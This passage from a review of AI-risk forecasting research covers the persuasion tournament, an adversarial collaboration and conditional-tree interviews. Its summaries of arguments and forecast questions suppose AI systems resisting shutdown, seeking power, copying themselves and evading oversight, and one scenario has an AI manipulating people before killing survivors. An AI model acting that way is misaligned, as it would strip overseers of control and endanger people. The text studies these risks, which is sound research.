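| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
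| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.0043% | 0.004% |

(The superforecasters' figure for AI catastrophe sometimes appears as 2.31%. Hadshar's tables and text have 2.13% throughout.)

Experts were more worried than superforecasters about AI and nuclear war, but the groups gave almost identical answers for asteroids and other non-human causes of extinction. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts weren't just worse at handling small probabilities. Astronomers and geologists have long records of these natural events, and the groups tended to agree where such records existed. Astral Codex Ten also found agreement on global warming and on how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

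The superforecasters ranked the dangers differently depending on whether the question was about catastrophe or extinction.

| Superforecasters, by 2100 | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 1.9% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.18% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1.3% |

The pathogen figures come from a survey held after the tournament, because the funders worried that open discussion of engineered pathogens could spread dangerous information. The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. One possible reason is that people in bunkers and on remote islands would probably survive a war or a plague, whereas an AI system could hunt for them.

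For the AI experts, the corresponding share is 3% out of 12%, or 25%. Their forecast of extinction from AI was about eight times the superforecasters', mostly because their forecast of a catastrophe was 5.6 times as high. The step from catastrophe to extinction contributes a factor of only 1.4. These ratios are a rough guide because they come from group medians rather than anyone's conditional forecasts, but they suggest that the disagreement was mostly about whether AI would cause a disaster at all.

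### Similar expectations, different conclusions

Experts and superforecasters disagreed much less about AI's near future. The full report, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, found little or no difference between their forecasts of how AI would perform by 2030 on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Experts expected advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, in 2046, and superforecasters expected it in 2060. Their median dates for an AI system writing three New York Times bestsellers were 2038 and 2050. When the organisers compared the most and least worried thirds of participants, they again found few short-term questions on which the medians differed much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on 38 questions that resolved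 by mid-2025, which gives little reason to prefer either group on accuracy.

The two groups disagreed about what capable AI would do to the world. AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while superforecasters gave it 2% to 3%. Karger thinks the superforecasters expected society to absorb new abilities gradually and under regulation.

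A survey after the tournament tested how much of the gap came from doubts about AGI, which it defined roughly as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as deeply. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median forecast that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 had been 0.225%, and the median supposing that AGI arrived by 2070 was 1%. The AI experts' medians were 2% and 6%. Assuming AGI therefore narrows the gap from a factor of nearly nine to a factor of six, but widens it from 1.8 percentage points to 5. The groups look more like Carla and Dev, who disagree about what an event would mean, than like Ana and Ben, who disagree about whether it will happen. The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up question didn't define human extinction or specify that AI had to be the cause.

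The teams' written arguments covered both parts of the dispute. Some doubters thought progress would stall without new breakthroughs. Others accepted that powerful AI was coming but thought that people would see the danger of giving it control over critical systems, or that it would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill millions of people in remote places. The worried side answered that AI would get control because it would be so much more efficient, and that a system might harm people without any ill will, for example by using up resources they need or acting first to prevent its own shutdown. They also feared that developers would have only a few chances to get such a system's goals right. Few of these claims can be tested within a couple of years.

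The two groups agreed more about how to allocate resources. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, both gave AI the largest share. The only exception came in the survey after the tournament, when superforecasters had to divide $50 billion in a world with no existing spending on any of the risks. They put nuclear war first and AI second. Someone can think AI is the smaller danger and still believe that an extra dollar would help most if spent on reducing it.

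Participants who gave high forecasts of the risk from AI also gave higher ones, on average, for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Karger offers two explanations, which the data can't distinguish. Some people may be more pessimistic, or they may have a considered view that the world is fragile, perhaps because they expect AI to make the other dangers worse.

### The disagreement inside each group

The forecasts behind the medians of 0.38% and 3% varied widely within each group. Among superforecasters, the highest probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. At least a tenth of them gave a probability below 0.00002%, or one in five million. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts' forecasts were spread fairly evenly from one in a thousand to near certainty. Their forecasts for 2030 ranged even more widely, across about ten powers of ten.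 Only the 15 generalists in existential risk were close to a consensus about 2100, and even their answers differed by a factor of ten or more.

How much this spread matters depends on how the forecasts are used. Half the superforecasters gave answers at or below 0.38%, so their answers hardly differed in percentage points. But if someone multiplies the risk by the value of what humanity stands to lose, the result is 3,000 times larger at 0.3% than at one in a million. Some of the spread may also come from people's unfamiliarity with tiny probabilities, because changes in wording moved a public sample's answers by several powers of ten.

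A confidence interval for a median measures how precisely a study has estimated the middle forecast, so it can be narrow even when forecasters disagree enormously. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noticed that the 95% interval for the superforecasters' forecast of extinction from any cause was surprisingly narrow, with an upper limit only twice the lower one. Another reader explained that the interval was for the median.

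Reciprocal scores seemed to offer a way to identify the better judges within each group. In both groups, people who were better at predicting others' answers tended to be less worried. Superforecasters in the top fifth gave a median probability of 0.088% that AI would cause human extinction, against 0.38% for all superforecasters. Experts in the top fifth gave a median of 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts.

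This is weak evidence that the lower forecasts are right. The top fifth of AI experts was five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and Hadshar notes that they are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. People also tend to assume that others think as they do. In the journal article on the tournament, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. Someone who makes this mistake loses points even if their own forecast of the danger is correct.

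### Why so few people changed their minds

At the private first stage, the median forecast of AI-caused human extinction by 2100 was 0.5% among superforecasters and 6% among AI experts. By the end, the medians were 0.38% and 3%. The gap narrowed from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The superforecasters' median also fell, so they moved slightly away from the experts' view.

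Even the fall in the experts' median forecast may not be due to persuasion. Karger mentions that news about AI safety during those months could have reassured them. The fall is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are independent of one another, and these people had been talking for months. Also, 51% of the experts left before the end, against 19% of the superforecasters. If the more worried experts were more likely to leave, the median would have fallen without anybody changing their mind. Karger thinks that the people who left wouldn't have updated much anyway. On the shorter-term questions, too few people gave both an early and a late forecast for the organisers to measure convergence.

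Several participants blamed the format. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, complained that the tournament spread the arguments across 59 questions. The organisers asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to argue about a few cruxes, such as how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Another participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics, then waiting more than a week for comments and forgetting the details in the meantime. The dozen teammates were mostly anonymous. Others wanted live calls instead of comment threads, or suspected that putting people in teams of superforecasters and experts had made both sides more stubborn.

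In the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, McCluskey also reported not noticing anyone with substantial knowledge of machine learning, though each participant met only a small fraction of the 169. If that was typical, the superforecasters had little reason to defer to the experts, and the experts' median is weak evidence of what machine-learning researchers believed.

Astral Codex Ten adds that many participants had probably never encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a few months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was too little time to absorb them. This fits McCluskey's best success, which was with a superforecaster who could not see how an AI system could ever understand causes. The superforecaster became less sure after McCluskey recommended the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematics of causation. But that was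 one obstacle among many, and most of the doubters McCluskey met saw recent progress as another round of the hype that had surrounded AI for decades.

Karger accepts some of this criticism. Karger followed the discussions as they happened and thought some were excellent, while others were like two ten-year-olds arguing about something neither understood. In one typical unproductive exchange, an expert would cite Ord's estimates and a superforecaster would reply that they were only one philosopher's opinion. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that if the team ran the tournament again, it would ask fewer questions, recruit experts more systematically and give the arguments more structure. But Karger points out that critics can say of any study that people should have thought for longer, and believes that this one got more engagement from experts and superforecasters than any earlier study of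 these risks.

Two findings suggest that more time by itself would not have closed the gap. Few of even the most active participants changed their minds. When the institute went back to a few of the forecasters in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed the public conversation about AI, most of them kept their forecasts. Neither finding is decisive, because the most active participants had the same long list of questions as everyone else and the May group was small.

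In the journal article, Karger and colleagues argue that the lack of movement is less puzzling if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, rather than weighing the evidence methodically, and felt freer to do so when no result could embarrass them. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. People who sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only after decades of further progress would show the same pattern, so it doesn't show that they were reasoning badly. It also doesn't explain why the superforecasters, whose forecasts were not extreme in that direction, moved so little. Rosenberg and colleagues' adversarial collaboration tested whether closer argument about AI alone would change forecasts more.

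## Bringing opposed forecasters together to find what divides them

Rosenberg and colleagues ran their adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, with 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe and 11 who were worried about it. To address complaints about the tournament, they limited the project to one subject, had moderators guide the arguments, and had participants help write the short-term questions. Forecasts still hardly moved, but the participants' answers show in much more detail where the two sides disagree.

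The team's 2024 report is about 150 pages long and includes every question and some of the debates. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is a 17-page version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*. It has a slightly different list of authors, and its subtitle refers to the "limits" of adversarial collaboration instead of the "potential and pitfalls" in the original subtitle.

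### Eleven on each side

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts from the tournament. All had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and they had stood out for good reasoning and a cooperative manner. For the other side, the researchers wanted people likely to put that chance above 10%. They began with names suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the study, then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalists who knew the subject.

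An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". Such a collapse would begin before 2100 and keep either the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022.

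The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. Some of the difference came from the sceptics' extra preparation. They read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, on why this century may be the most important in history, and most of them attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk.

Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. The two summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators led about 35 of these hour-long calls. They also started discussions on an online forum and stepped in when the debate became combative.

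The participants and researchers came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, the researchers turned the best 11 or so into questions, 33 in all, and asked participants to spend ten minutes forecasting each. They then wrote stricter versions of the most promising ideas and asked participants to spend about an hour on each of four questions. Three would resolve by 2030 and the fourth by 2070.

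### Small movements, partly caused by the news

The median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group. Argument may have caused these small shifts, but so may the release of GPT-4 just before the study began and the early reactions to it from regulators and the public.

Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six gave the policy response as their reason. One of these went from 60% to 30%, citing a change in public awareness that had culminated in a joint statement by leading figures in AI. Together, these three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which members of the group lowered their forecasts. (One of them had simply not considered regulation before, so thinking harder may have mattered as much as the news.)

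The concerned group had 11 members, so its median was a single person's forecast. That person went from 25% to 20% because people in influential positions had taken the risk more seriously than expected. If they had not moved, the group's median would still have been 25%.

Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered theirs, one made no change and one corrected a typing error. Discussion did affect some of them. One raised a forecast from 0.4% to 1.1% after considering a period in which AI systems were gaining control over people but were not yet clearly superior to them. Another doubled a very low forecast because most other people's were higher.

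Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change of mind. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one described some change in their own or their opponents' beliefs, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars had results from their joint studies to discuss, while Rosenberg's participants had no new experiment and could draw only on each other's reasons and the news.

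### Each side could state the other's case

The first of the study's four hypotheses was that the two sides disagreed because they had not understood each other. At the end, the researchers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. They then compared each group's own arguments with the other group's version of them.

Each group mostly understood the other's arguments. The concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' arguments that many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for worry was largely theoretical. The sceptics, in turn, correctly reported the concerned group's arguments that AI was improving fast, that alignment was hard, and that competition would make developers less careful.

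The sceptics missed one argument, the first on the concerned group's list, which was that survival would require many things to go right. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study noticed that nothing like it appeared in the sceptics' summary. The sceptics instead emphasised a precautionary argument, that people should be very careful about extreme dangers even when they are unlikely, which the concerned group emphasised much less. So the sceptics seem to have understood the concerned group's individual arguments better than the assumption behind them.

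Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the first hypothesis in their summary and strong evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems more accurate, because the researchers themselves judged how well the lists matched, and some participants still thought the other side misunderstood them. Seven of the sceptics were satisfied with the other group's understanding of their views and one was dissatisfied, while six of the concerned participants were satisfied and three were not.

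### Near-term disagreements that hardly matter

The second hypothesis was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. They did, often by a wide margin. The median concerned participant gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before their release, while the median sceptic gave it 10%. But finding out whether this happened would not change either participant's forecast of catastrophe. On at least one question, the sceptics expected more of AI than the concerned group did. They gave a 20% chance, compared with the concerned group's 10%, that AI would be responsible for solving one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics.

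Required testing was one of six questions that had no value of information for the median member of either group.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| US economy grows by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% |
| US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% | 10% |
| Members of one US party are at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority | 20% | 20% |
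| AI alone writes five published review articles and five top-ten apps | 20% | 5% |
| Four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence | 65% | 14% |
| At least 40% of a panel from other sciences accept instrumental convergence | 50% | 30% |

Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gathering resources and avoiding being switched off. Both groups thought it important to the debate, so the last two questions probably failed because of how the researchers framed them. One participant said that such examples would be easy to produce, and another said that everything depended on who was judging. The economic growth question failed for different reasons. Many participants saw no clear link between US growth and AI risk, and several pointed out that the economy had grown by 4% a year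 in the late 1990s without AI.

The next table shows the questions due by 2030 with the highest median value of information for each side. The last two columns give that value as a percentage of the maximum.

| Event by 2030 | Ranked high by | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Value, concerned | Value, sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | Sceptics | 30% | 5% | 0.43% | 1.15% |
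| Top superforecasters are 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.45% |
| AI swings a democratic election without human direction | Sceptics | 2% | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.03% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | Sceptics | 30% | 5% | 0.38% | 0.04% |
| The US and China join an international AI safety body | Sceptics | 25% | 15% | 0.71% | 0.03% |
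| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecast of catastrophe | Concerned | 20% | 3% | 2.43% | 0% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | Concerned | 11.5% | 2% | 2.04% | 0% |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | Concerned | 25% | 1% | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Most people who have studied a theoretical solution to alignment think it should work | Concerned | 5% | 5% | 1.51% | 0.01% |

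The concerned group mostly wanted to know whether alignment was going well. The sceptics were more interested in whether anything could kill everyone and whether AI systems would really seek power. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the top cruxes did not overlap, except that each side cared about its own experts' views. That conclusion depends on the ranking method, because the METR question comes second for the sceptics when ranked by share of the maximum, which makes it one of the best questions for both sides.

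The researchers estimate that any one near-term question explains about 5% to 10% of the disagreement, but this range mixes reductions in disagreement with how much individuals expected to learn. For the median pair of opponents, the METR question would remove 5.35% of the disagreement, or 5.69% in its ten-minute version. The higher figures are for expected learning, which need not bring people any closer to their opponents. Each person's most informative question was worth a median of 5.3% of the maximum in the concerned group and 9.5% among the sceptics. Choosing each person's best question from more than 30 quick forecasts also tends to exaggerate its value.

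### Which answers would bring the sides together

People can learn a lot from a question and still end up disagreeing more. The table gives the percentage of the median pair's disagreement that each question is expected to remove. A negative figure means the disagreement is expected to grow.

| Event by 2030 unless stated | Disagreement removed |
|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the three dangerous abilities | 5.35% |
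| A robot controlled by AI assembles a complex model car from instructions | 2.81% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2.11% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 2.01% |
| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 1.43% |
| Annual investment in AI falls to a quarter of its 2021 level or less | −1.61% |
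| Most people who have studied a theoretical solution to alignment think it should work | −1.95% |
| The world economy grows by more than 15% in a year (by 2070) | −5.34% |
| The US adopts at least four of twelve proposed AI policies | −7.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their forecast of catastrophe | −10.33% |

The METR question was the best convergent crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting both versions, while the next question was best for only seven. It is still the leading candidate even though the comparison isn't quite fair, because all 22 participants answered its one-hour version, whereas at most eight of the concerned group answered any of the ten-minute questions. As with Blake and Yael, most of the expected convergence would come from the question resolving "no".

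Participants disagreed about what a "yes" would mean. Kim, a sceptic (all names are aliases), would raise their forecast from 0.02% to 5%, fearing a self-copying AI that nobody could track down. Ume, a concerned participant, would drop from 60% to 3%. Ume thought it would be reckless to let a powerful system demonstrate such abilities in the open, and that if a demonstration happened anyway, the system was probably safe and cooperating. The idea of evaluators good enough to catch the behaviour reassured other concerned participants. Some sceptics suspected that safety organisations had an incentive to find it.

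The wording allowed such differences. On LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post found parts of it confusing. The reader thought that, for models built to run on specialised hardware, one version of the test would be much harder than the other criteria and would take a team of human engineers.

The strongest divergent crux was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. The median pair here was Riley, a concerned participant whose forecast was 30%, and Claire, a sceptic whose forecast was close to zero and would stay there whatever the researchers decided. Riley's forecast would fall to 15% if the researchers halved theirs and rise to 33.8% if they didn't. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that they would, and so expected no change on average. Claire put the chance at only 1%, and so should expect Riley to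 become more worried and the gap between them to grow by about 3.6 percentage points.

These figures don't rule out a larger role for events before 2030. The researchers didn't ask what people would think if several surprising things happened together, and they acknowledge that better questions may exist. They also suggest that a big disagreement is unlikely to depend on a single question, because people with such a question would already disagree less. But one answer would settle Ana and Ben's dispute even though they are 20 points apart, so researchers have to question real opponents to find out whether the same is true of them.

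### Similar fears over a thousand years

The third hypothesis was that the two sides differed about the longer term. One participant suggested a survey on a wider range of outcomes, and it found an unexpected similarity. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI and the median concerned participant 40%. Severe harm meant extinction, the loss of more than half the population, or average life satisfaction in the median country below 4 out of 10. (It was about 5.7 when the survey took place.)

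This comparison changes both the kinds of harm and the period. The survey has enough detail to separate the two.

| | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 (final forecasts) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| Any severe harm by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any severe harm within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

Counting more kinds of harm brings the forecasts much closer as a ratio but pushes them further apart in percentage points. Only extending the period brings them closer on both measures. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, and gave 3% for the following century and 1% for the eight centuries after that. The sceptics gave 12% and 20% for the same periods. The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because nobody has a record of forecasting over a thousand years. Two groups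 with very little idea of what will happen could easily arrive at 30% and 40%.

Both sides expected powerful AI this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group, and three sceptics answered "never".

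The researchers called three sceptics to ask about the four-century gap. The sceptics expected a "long tail" of important tasks that still needed people, as had happened with self-driving cars. They also thought physical skills would lag behind mental ones, useful training data might run out, and society might decide against using the most powerful systems. The median sceptic gave a 20% chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, while the concerned group gave 4%.

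The concerned group expected AI to change the world more than the sceptics did, for better as well as worse. It gave a 38% chance of a world in 2100 with powerful AI in use and life satisfaction above 8 out of 10, while the sceptics gave 13.5%. The sceptics thought a middling world, with satisfaction between 4 and 8, was more likely.

The largest disagreement was over whether AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, which one group put at 12% and the other at about 0.02%. Part of this dispute was about how hard it would be to kill everyone. Claire doubted that a disaster elsewhere would destroy Iqaluit, a Canadian city of nearly 10,000 people that can't be reached by road. Pascal, on the other side, imagined an AI that first spent years making itself popular and reshaping the world until few people lived anywhere so remote. But the difficulty of killing the last survivors can't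 explain most of the gap, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years.

Many sceptics did not find their own low forecasts reassuring. One said a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should prompt the same policy response as a 25% chance.

### Growth as danger or as proof of control

Economists and AI researchers often argue about whether AI will cause explosive growth. The study's one-hour question on this was whether the world economy would exceed its previous peak by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The concerned group's median probability was 43% and the sceptics' was 2%. The highest forecast among the sceptics, 11.2%, was below the lowest in the concerned group, 15%.

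People on the same side disagreed about what such growth would mean. If it happened, ten of the 22 participants would be more worried about catastrophe, eight would be less worried, and four would not change their forecasts. In the concerned group, five would be more worried and six less. Among the sceptics, five would be more worried and two less.

Vincent and Stella, both in the concerned group, show how far apart allies can be.

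| | Vincent | Stella |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of 15% growth | 35% | 52% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it happens | 60% | 1% |
| Chance of catastrophe if it does not | 13.9% | 19.8% |
| Overall chance of catastrophe | 30% | 10% |

Vincent thought that AI able to transform the economy would have a lot in common with AI able to destroy the world. Stella had noticed that the rules excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Growth under those rules would mean people had learned to manage extremely powerful systems, and Stella could think of only contrived ways for a catastrophe to follow. If that growth occurred, the gap between their forecasts would widen from 20 points to 59. If it didn't, Stella would be more worried than Vincent.

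Whether explosive growth will happen was the most informative question for the concerned group, with a median value of 8.93% of the maximum. The group medians don't show this, at 26% if the growth happens and 20% if it doesn't, because large movements in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Debates about explosive growth usually concentrate on whether it will happen, but these answers suggest that at least as much effort should go into working out what it would imply.

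### Base rates against chains of argument

The fourth hypothesis was that the two sides disagreed about more than AI. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would wipe out a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought it was the claim that humans would remain safe alongside something much more intelligent, given that many large mammals had died out after humans reached their continents.

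The sceptics relied on base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and on the observation that societies usually change slowly. The concerned group thought that AI had no good precedent and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics replied that such arguments often sound convincing but turn out to be wrong.

Teshi, a concerned participant, pointed out that both sides multiplied probabilities, but one started from the conditions needed for extinction and the other from those needed for survival. Suppose there are four independent conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. If extinction requires all four, its probability is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If survival requires all four, the probability of extinction is about 94%. Teshi called the first approach "default-success" and the second "default-failure", and neither calculation can show which default is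 right.

The same problem came up in a call between Wesley, from the concerned group, and the sceptic Blake. Blake didn't know whether anyone would invent adequate safeguards in time, yet put the risk at about one in a thousand. Blake argued that the world was too complicated for events to follow the theorists' scenarios. Wesley asked, "Why does the complexity save you?" The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake accepted that this might be fair. Wesley wanted to know why humanity would survive in nearly all of those possibilities, and doubted that forecasts could resolve most of their disagreement.

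The clearest numerical sign of this divide is that the two sides cared about different people's opinions. For each side, the most informative question due to resolve by 2030 was whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. If the superforecasters' median reached 5%, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%. If three of the five alignment researchers halved their forecasts, the median concerned participant would move to 6%, while the median sceptic would not change their forecast. People may assume that whatever persuaded thinkers they trust would persuade them too, rather than simply deferring to them. One sceptic, Gus, said that the alignment researchers seemed to think very differently and that any response would depend on why they had changed their minds.

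Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's post questioned whether all this amounts to a difference in worldview. One argued that it would be a general difference only if the concerned group also trusted long theoretical arguments on other subjects, and that making an exception for AI might be special pleading. Another thought the difference came from the positions themselves. Anyone who expects the future to break with the past has to explain why, and the explanation will usually be theoretical, whereas someone who expects continuity can just point to the record. A third accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong even when there is a good reason for making them.

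The study can't show which of these explanations is right, because participants weren't asked how they reason about anything else. In the tournament, people worried about AI also tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear weapons. This suggests that something general is involved, but doesn't show that it is trust in theory. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the sources of disagreement into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. A rule about how far to trust a long argument doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories, but it affects how much someone will believe a conclusion drawn from such premises.

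### What 22 hand-picked people can show

The study doesn't show how common it is for informed people to argue for two months and still disagree by a factor of more than 100. The researchers chose the groups because they disagreed, so the distance between the medians doesn't measure how divided experts are in general. The two camps also weren't sharply separated, since the highest initial forecast among the sceptics was 3% and the lowest among the concerned participants was 4%.

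The sceptics had also been through the tournament and ended it with forecasts below 1%, so the researchers had in effect selected people whom months of argument had failed to persuade. Sceptics new to the subject might have moved more. People recruited for their good work in a demanding tournament are also likely to be diligent whatever they think about AI. This complicates the researchers' suggestion that the sceptics may be more conscientious, which is based on their meeting more deadlines and spending longer on each question.

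Open Philanthropy had an unusually large role in the study. It funded the work, suggested concerned participants, recommended reading for the sceptics and provided one of the visiting specialists. Its researchers would also judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. This involvement doesn't show that the results lean in a particular direction, but the concerned group may represent one network of people with similar arguments, and others who are worried about AI might have chosen different cruxes.

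Many of the rankings depend on fewer than 22 people. Only five to eight concerned participants answered each ten-minute question. The researchers also discarded 13 sets of answers, four of which were to the sceptics' top question, about superforecasters changing their minds.

Rosenberg and colleagues used a bootstrap test to see how much the rankings depended on chance. They repeatedly drew new groups of 11 at random from the original participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once, and recalculated the medians each time. For the concerned group, the question about 15% growth ranked above almost every other question in every draw, and the one about alignment researchers did nearly as well. The sceptics' top question ranked above each rival in about 75% of draws, but much of the order below it was noise. The test shows how the rankings might vary among similar people, but it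 can't correct for how the researchers found the participants or for mistakes in the forecasts.

There is direct evidence that participants misjudged how they would react to new information. Concerned participants mostly said that new AI policies would change their forecasts very little. Their median forecast was 20% if four of the twelve policies were adopted and 23% if they weren't. Yet three of them lowered their forecasts during the study because of early signs of regulation or official concern, one by 30 points. If people misjudge their own reactions this badly, the rankings may place some good cruxes too low and some poor ones too high.

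The choice of questions was another limitation, because the participants and researchers had only eight weeks to produce and test them. Rosenberg and colleagues invited readers to suggest better ones, and the institute was already interviewing AI experts to find them.

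## Interviewing experts to find more informative questions

Opponents in the adversarial collaboration looked for cruxes together, but for *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed people one at a time. Between May 2022 and October 2023, they asked 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to each build a conditional tree for U, which here was AI causing the world's population to fall below 5,000 by 2100. The tree starts with a forecast of U, branches on whether nearer events happen, and ends each branch with a revised forecast of U.

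Most of the experts, whom the researchers found through their funder and their own contacts, were already worried. Of the 21, 13 gave U more than a 10% chance and only one gave it less than 1%.

### An hour with one expert

The interviewer first explained the tree and offered $1,000 if the interview led to one of the project's most informative questions. The expert gave a forecast of U and named the main forces behind it. The expert then thought of events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by about 2030 and would raise their forecast of U a lot. They chose the best event, or combined several, and forecast U again, assuming it had happened. They repeated this for about 2050 and 2070, each time looking for a stronger warning sign further along the same path. Experts who expected AI to advance quickly could choose earlier dates.

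A complete tree also needs the probability of each event and a forecast for the branch where it doesn't happen. The interviewers usually followed only the path of rising risk and didn't ask how likely each event was, which McCaslin and colleagues regret. With that probability, they could have used the law of total probability to calculate the forecast for the other branch.

One interviewee, coded CX, listed three events. The first was AI systems locking large numbers of people out of some important part of life, as a blacklist might, and the authorities responding poorly. The second was AI causing deaths on a large scale, again with a poor response. The third was nobody having built an aligned AGI by 2070.

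The researchers then wrote questions with strict resolution criteria. CX's first event would count as having happened if it met any one of five tests. For example, AI systems might stop at least 5% of a democracy's adult citizens from voting in a national election, or restrict the movement of more than 3% of a country's residents for three months. The second event required AI to kill more than a million people within a year without any human in charge intending it. Two years later, a panel would also have to judge that the world's response had cut the chance of a repeat by less than 10%. The 24 interviews produced 75 questions, some of which the team never finished writing.

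### One branch in numbers

Seven superforecasters later built a fuller tree from four of the leading questions, giving forecasts for all sixteen combinations of answers. A simplified version with two questions starts at a 0.94% chance of extinction. Its most dangerous branch has two steps:

1. By 2030, a panel of biologists agrees that someone could probably create a pathogen capable of threatening human extinction within 70 years, and a sizeable minority thinks it could cost less than $5 million.
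2. By 2050, AI kills more than a million people and the response is inadequate, as in CX's second question.

The superforecasters gave a 2.82% chance that both events would happen, in which case their forecast of extinction would be 6.21%. This branch contributes 0.0282 × 6.21 = 0.18 percentage points of their original 0.94% forecast, or nearly a fifth. If neither event happened, the forecast would fall by about half. In the full tree, the forecast would be multiplied by 10.7 if all four warning signs appeared.

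### Tree questions against popular ones

To test whether the interviews were useful, the researchers compared the resulting tree questions with popular questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can forecast. Eight superforecasters who had been sceptics in the adversarial collaboration rated the questions. They first spent about a minute on each tree question, then about 20 minutes on each of a smaller set, which eventually included 13 tree questions and ten from the websites. The researchers scored each question by its value of information as a percentage of the maximum.

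Nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher than all ten platform questions. Among questions due by 2030, McCaslin and colleagues describe the average tree question as "nine times more informative" (p = .025). The published scores average 1.22% for tree questions and 0.12% for platform questions, a ratio of about ten. For questions due between 2040 and 2070, the ratio was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

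A separate group of 11 concerned experts also rated some of the questions, with four to six experts answering each. The table shows the leading tree questions and three platform questions.

| Event | Source | Value, superforecasters | Value, experts |
|---|---|---|---|
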